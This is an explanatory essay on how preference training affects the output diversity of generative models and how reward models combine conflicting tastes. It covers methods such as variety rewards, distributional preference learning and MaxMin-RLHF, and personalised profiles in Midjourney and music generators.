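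The examples a model imitates seem to matter a great deal. Olmo's Think line was trained on about 2.3 million answers from two other AI models. Its Instruct line started from the resulting version and trained on answers from more sources, and some of the variety came back. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the examples. Some of the preference pairs in the Instruct line's DPO stage also came from a GPT model acting as judge, so human raters aren't directly responsible for all of the later loss of variety.

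Other models may behave differently. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Models keep writing one story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, which *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traced to documents in the training data.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions that skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. These kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety. But the training rewarded tasks such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, so this result doesn't show how training on human votes would affect a base model's variety. Training a base model directly on story preferences would test the claim much better.

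Some of the lost variety may also have been worthless. A base model can wander off the subject, which makes its outputs more varied but no better. On tasks whose answers can be checked, unlike stories, the researchers removed wrong answers and measured the loss of variety again. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained, but on a set of programming problems only 38 per cent did.

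The base model's 16 stories for each prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories. After either full course of training, that number fell to about 2.6. The stories became more similar in meaning, even though their wording became more varied. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's over 97 per cent of the time.

### Rewarding variety during training

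DarwinTunes used random mutations to keep producing new material. Developers of language models can instead include variety in the reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a method that has the model write several responses to a request, scores each for quality Q and for difference from the others D, and uses the product:

$$r_i=Q_i\,D_i.$$

Multiplying the quality and distinctiveness scores makes it harder for a story to score well just by being strange. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A decent, fairly distinctive story with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.24, while unusual nonsense with 0.1 and 1.0 gets 0.10. Adding the scores would put the nonsense ahead, by 1.1 to 1.0. But multiplying can also give a superb story a low score if it resembles the others. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it gets 0.09, slightly less than the nonsense.

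Developers can also change which pairs they use for preference training. Some methods choose examples that are both good and rare. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that accept ties, so two equally good responses don't have to become a winner and a loser. These versions would let developers use the tied votes that researchers often remove from arena data.

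Reports differ on how much quality is lost when a model's output is made more varied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewards both diversity and quality, in creative writing among other tasks, and reports that both improved. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains a single model on examples that combine passages from a base model and a preference-trained one. It reports more varied narratives with "minimal impact on quality", and people who compared the results preferred its model for creativity. Other methods involve a clearer trade-off. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that replaced the KL penalty with other measures of distance, which made output more varied but less aligned with people's preferences. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), extra training on creative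 writing made a model's output more varied but made the model worse at following instructions, so the researchers applied only part of the change before they rewarded diversity.

Measures of both quality and variety can mislead. A judge that prefers familiar text will give unusual stories lower marks, so variety will seem to reduce quality more than it does. Software that compares meanings can overstate how much variety has increased. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one software measure of variety more than tripled, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

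### Whether one reader needs variety

A person who asks for one bedtime story wants a good one and may not care what else the model could have written. The Olmo results suggest that training makes a good story more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful responses. On this view, a generator does what people asked when it reliably gives them its best work.

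The argument is strong for a single request, but weaker for people who ask repeatedly or share what they get. Suppose 30 pupils ask the same model for a story, and it uses one plot 90 per cent of the time. About 27 of them will hand in that plot. If the model used it 30 per cent of the time, only about nine would. Each pupil might still prefer that plot to the one they would otherwise have received, but the teacher, who reads all 30 stories, gets less variety.

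A developer could keep a consistent default and let people ask for variety when they want it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting and similar methods can't solve the problem alone, because training has already removed the variety. But they tested switching off the model's written reasoning, which is very different from asking for several stories. In Tulu, Verbalized Sampling recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety in poems, so much of that variety seems to survive training.

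Pairwise votes can't show how much variety people want. A rater comparing two stories can't report that one of them is the tenth about a lighthouse keeper that month. To measure the demand for variety, researchers could show readers ten stories from each of two generators, all written for the same request, and ask which set they prefer.

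## Training for one person or for several groups instead of an average

Suppose 60 per cent of listeners slightly prefer song A to song B, valuing A at 1 and B at 0.9. The other 40 per cent strongly prefer B, valuing B at 1 and A at 0. On average, listeners value B at 0.94 and A at only 0.60. A generator that made B instead of A would please the larger group almost as much and the smaller group much more. But if all listeners vote for the song they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40.

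Real listeners are less consistent, and this changes the result. If their choices are as noisy as the Bradley–Terry formula implies at these values, the larger group picks A 52 per cent of the time and the smaller group 27 per cent, so A gets only 42 per cent of the votes. B's fitted score is 0.31 higher than A's, close to the true difference in average value of 0.34. Strength of feeling affects the votes here because people who hardly care vote almost at random.

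The more consistently people pick the option they prefer, the less their votes depend on how strongly they prefer it. Once the larger group picks A five times in six and the smaller group always picks B, the vote is tied, although B is still worth much more on average.

### How one score combines different tastes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. This could be the rater's identity, their mood or the question they were answering. They prove that, with unlimited votes, the ranking by Borda count described at the start holds even when hidden context affects the choices. Among n outputs, the Borda count of output a is its average chance of beating each of the others:

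$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a \text{ beats } b).$$

We can add a third song, C, to the example, again assuming that people vote consistently. The larger group ranks the songs A, B, C and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40 per cent of the votes against A and all of them against C, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B first. It scores B about 0.3 points above A, so it predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, although A won 60 per cent of the votes on that pair.

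*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failings of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. In this example, the Borda count picks the song with the higher average value only because C is on the list. Nobody changed their mind about A or B, and a different third song could have helped A instead. For a generator, the rivals are the other outputs it makes, which change as developers train it and collect more votes.

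The reward model does rank outputs by average value if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every output. This is unlikely for music, where some songs divide listeners much more than others. A better formula can't solve the problem. Suppose the larger group valued A at 1 and B at 0, while the smaller group valued B at 1 and A at 0.9. If everyone voted for the output they valued more, A would still get 60 per cent of the votes, but it would now have the higher average value, 0.96 against 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average values from votes alone, however many votes there are.

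Ratings do contain this information. A model fitted to ratings in the usual way, like the LAION predictor, learns the average rating. Developers who chose comparisons instead gave up some of the information in ratings. But anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate a rating, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

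The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. In the three-song example, the larger group could put A first by voting for C over B, even though they prefer B.

### Predicting a range of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each output. In one version, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts votes with

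$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92 per cent of the votes. If both are 2, it should win only 64 per cent. The method needs nothing beyond ordinary votes, so a developer can apply it to old collections that don't identify the raters.

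The researchers tested it on chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The network didn't know which question applied to which pair. To measure the effect of hidden context, the researchers calculated

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{E}(s^2)},$$

the share of the variation in value that comes from the answers themselves. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness votes alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness votes alone, but fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined them. The same measure could help show whether it matters that TuneJury's training data mixes votes about preference with votes about fit to a description.

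They also used the ranges to choose between answers. On requests designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. Another version of their method, which scored each answer by roughly the lowest 1 per cent of its range, did so 13 per cent of the time. This version was two percentage points less accurate than the standard model at identifying helpful answers.

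That kind of caution makes sense for harmful answers but not for songs. Suppose a divisive song has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a bland one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The 1st percentile is about −1.3 for the divisive song and just above zero for the bland one, so the cautious rule picks the bland song. A wide range of scores can also come from careless voting, and even when it comes from differences in taste, it doesn't show who loves the song.

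### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose a way to train one generator for several groups. They need to know which votes came from the same rater, and they decide in advance how many groups to look for. Their procedure assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own raters' votes, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The generator then learns to raise the average score of whichever group u is currently worst off:

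$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r_u(y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

In the two-song example, without the KL penalty, the best generator under this rule makes A one time in eleven, which gives each group an average value of 0.91. The calculation doesn't use group sizes, so the result would be the same if only 1 per cent of listeners disliked A.

In the main experiments, the language model GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different preferences. The researchers varied the ratio between the groups to show the problem with a single reward model. They trained a version of the chatbot Tulu 2 with each reward model and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the original Tulu 2.

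| Training | Reward model accuracy, larger group | Smaller group | Chatbot's win rate, larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 58% | 60% |

At a ratio of 10 to 1, the single reward model predicts the smaller group's choices worse than a coin toss would. A developer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy on test votes with the same mix would be about 69 per cent, the same as with equal groups.

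MaxMin-RLHF did better for the smaller group with almost no loss for the larger one. However, the description of the experiment suggests that its raters came from the two groups in equal numbers. The fairest comparison is therefore with the first row, over which the gains are 2 and 8 percentage points. On the two other sets of preferences the researchers tested, the gains over equal groups were 1 to 3 points. All of these tests used only 50 requests, and the results don't show how well the method would find and protect a group that supplied one vote in eleven.

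The method also had an easy task in a smaller experiment on film reviews, where 80 per cent of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. The trained model learned to satisfy both groups by writing short, positive reviews. But a song usually can't be both a quiet ballad and fast techno, so a single generator has to divide its output between them or let the listener choose.

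The groups' scores also can't be compared directly, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding ten to all of one group's scores would change none of that reward model's predictions, but it would make the group look well served, and the generator would learn to please the others. A developer has to set a common zero point, for example by measuring how much each group's average score has improved since training began. The developer still can't tell from votes within the groups whether a one-point improvement means as much to one group as to another.

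*MPO* (2025) raises more practical objections to MaxMin-RLHF. Balancing competing goals can make training unstable, and training several reward models is expensive.

The developer also has to choose how many groups there are, although the procedure finds the groups from people's votes, so nobody has to sort raters by age or country. If there are too few groups, an unusual taste gets merged into a larger group, and if there are too many, each reward model has few votes to learn from. Even in a collection as large as MusicRL's, a group that made 1 per cent of the choices would supply only 3,000, not far above the minimum that reward models needed in Gao and colleagues' text experiments. Measuring several describable qualities, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for images, avoids dividing people into groups, but somebody then has to choose the qualities.

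### Predicting one user's choices

A developer can avoid sorting users into fixed groups by giving the reward model a record of the user's past choices along with the output. The MusicRL team suggested training models for individual users, but TuneJury, from Kim and colleagues, and the other music judges described earlier give each output the same score for every user. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) says that judgements of music vary widely between people, but it trains a generator on shared scores for text adherence and production quality, and on a shared measure related to musicality.

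*P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that judges chatbot answers for a particular user. It uses the person's earlier choices to write a description of what they seem to want, then judges new answers against that description. It predicted 65 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 63 per cent for OpenAI's o3, a general language model, and 61 per cent for a fine-tuned Bradley–Terry model with nearly nine times as many parameters. Knowing the user therefore helps, but the model still gets about a third of the choices wrong.

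In one example, the user asks for music recommendations, and the model concludes from past choices that this person likes concrete lists of artists and songs and cares a lot about accuracy. Knowing this helps a chatbot write a good recommendation but reveals little about which song the person would enjoy. Other examples show the same user wanting different things in different situations, so even a personal score can be an average over moods and purposes.

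### Midjourney's personal profiles

The image generator Midjourney has offered personalisation since June 2024. The Decoder's article *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* explains that requests leave many details open, which Midjourney previously filled in according to its users' combined preferences. With personalisation, a user's own preferences have more influence on those details. Someone who asks for a cat in a field of poppies still gets one, but the colours, lighting and style can change.

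Users create a profile by picking the image they prefer from each pair they are shown. At first they needed at least 200 ratings or likes. Midjourney later said that 40 ratings were enough to start a profile, that it should be fairly stable by 200, and that 2,000 would still improve it. According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, an early guide to the feature, users can adjust the strength of the effect on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They can also share a code that lets other people generate images with their profile.

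Midjourney's Version 7, released on 3 April 2025, was its first with personalisation on by default. Engadget's *Midjourney launches its new V7 AI image model* reports that people had to rank at least 200 pairs of images before they could test it, though they could then switch personalisation off. Midjourney's *V7 Alpha* announcement says unlocking the profile takes about five minutes. If that covers all 200 pairs, people spend an average of about 1.5 seconds on each.

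Personalisation was still standard at Midjourney in 2026. Version 8.1, released on 30 April, requires users to have unlocked a global profile, according to the company's *Version* page. Version 8.2 became the default on 24 July, according to the online guide *AI Image Generation*, and accepts global profiles made for version 7. Midjourney's *Version 8.2* announcement says that this version understands users' tastes much better, especially those of people with many ratings, but gives no figures. The company has also enlarged the pool of images for new profiles.

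The larger pool matters because a profile can only reflect differences between the images a user has seen. Suppose 20 of a user's 200 pairs show a photograph beside a painting, and the user picks the photograph 12 times. A user with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Midjourney can presumably combine each user's choices with what it has learned from other users, but a taste that few of them share would still be hard to detect.

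The ratings also affect people who don't use personalisation. Midjourney's *V8.1 Updates* tells users that their rating data is helping improve the next version. The shared generator may therefore depend most on the people who rate the most images, so individual profiles don't remove the population gap.

Midjourney's announcements don't report whether people prefer images made with their own profiles. Because profile codes can be shared, a user could test this by generating images from the same requests with their own profile, a stranger's profile and no profile, then choosing between them without knowing which was which. If the stranger's profile did as well as their own, personalisation might just be making images more attractive in general.

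### Albums for individual listeners

Most work on personalised music uses evidence other than votes between two clips. The 2025 survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* describes methods that learn from listening histories, ratings, and likes and subscriptions on music services. One method collects feedback on the music it generates and revises the music in response.

In *PAG-Agent*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected ten favourite songs from each of 100 participants, along with details such as age, occupation, personality type and cultural background. An AI model used the audio of eight of each person's songs and these details to write a description of their taste, including styles to avoid. A second model turned this description into instructions for a music generator such as Suno V5, which needed no further training.

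The researchers later asked 50 of the participants to rate generated albums from 1 to 5, without telling them that any of the music had been made for them. The "direct" version in the table used the same information without first turning it into a description of the person's taste.

| Album | Musicality | Personal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instructions | 4.30 | 3.68 |
| Direct | 4.42 | 4.12 |
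| With a taste description | 4.40 | 4.76 |

The participants found the albums about equally good as music but clearly differed in how much they liked them. A judge of general musicality would have found almost no difference between the two personalised versions. This is the best evidence here that an average score misses something people care about.

The study is small, though, and participants didn't rate albums made for one another, so some of the improvement could come from more detailed instructions producing albums that almost anyone would like. Mao and colleagues tried to check for this by automatically measuring how specific each album was to its intended listener. Albums made with a taste description scored higher, but the measure relied on AI models to judge the match.

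The automatic measures are also partly circular, because an AI model inferred each person's "true" taste from the same songs and personal details that were given to the generator. On these measures, personal details alone matched people's taste about as well as songs alone (0.61 against 0.60), and the combination did best, at 0.74. But giving the generator more of that information should improve the match even if age and personality type are poor predictors of what somebody enjoys. A developer who relied on such scores could give people music that fits a stereotype of them. The participants' own ratings are more convincing, but the researchers didn't use them to test songs and personal details separately.

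### Narrow profiles and changing tastes

Training a generator for one person removes the conflict between listeners, but it can still exaggerate that person's preference. Suppose someone picks quiet piano music over loud guitar music 60 per cent of the time, because they want guitar on some days. As in the love-song example, a generator trained on those choices with a weak KL penalty would make almost nothing but quiet piano music, even on the days they wanted guitar.

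A user can keep separate profiles to avoid this. Midjourney allows several, and *Introducing personalization on mobile*, from its sister service for anime-style images, Niji Journey, recommends using them for different projects. This works for tastes the user already knows about, but it doesn't help someone discover music or pictures they have never thought to ask for.

Some tests of personalisation would even penalise a system for helping people discover new tastes. Under the *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026), a system succeeds if a judge can't distinguish its picture from something the person might plausibly create or share. A picture unlike anything the person has made before would probably fail, even if they loved it. Developers can reserve some outputs for styles outside the person's profile, but users would then see more pictures they dislike.

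People's tastes also change. If all ratings count equally and somebody who has given 2,000 ratings adds 40 after a change of taste, the new ratings make up only about 2 per cent of the total. Giving recent choices more weight would help, but a passing mood could then distort the profile. Users can start a new profile if they realise that the old one no longer suits them.

Training on one person's votes doesn't make each vote more informative. The Decoder reports that the ratings users give images to build their profiles in Midjourney's version 7 don't account for the context of a request. Somebody who prefers a bright landscape in a quick comparison may want a bleak one for a book cover. A person's liking for a song or picture can also change with repetition, which a quick choice doesn't record.

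Favourite songs may be better evidence in this respect, because people have usually heard them many times and in different situations. Mao and colleagues' participants could draw on that experience when they named their ten songs, but not when they rated the generated albums, so their ratings don't show whether any of those albums would become favourites.
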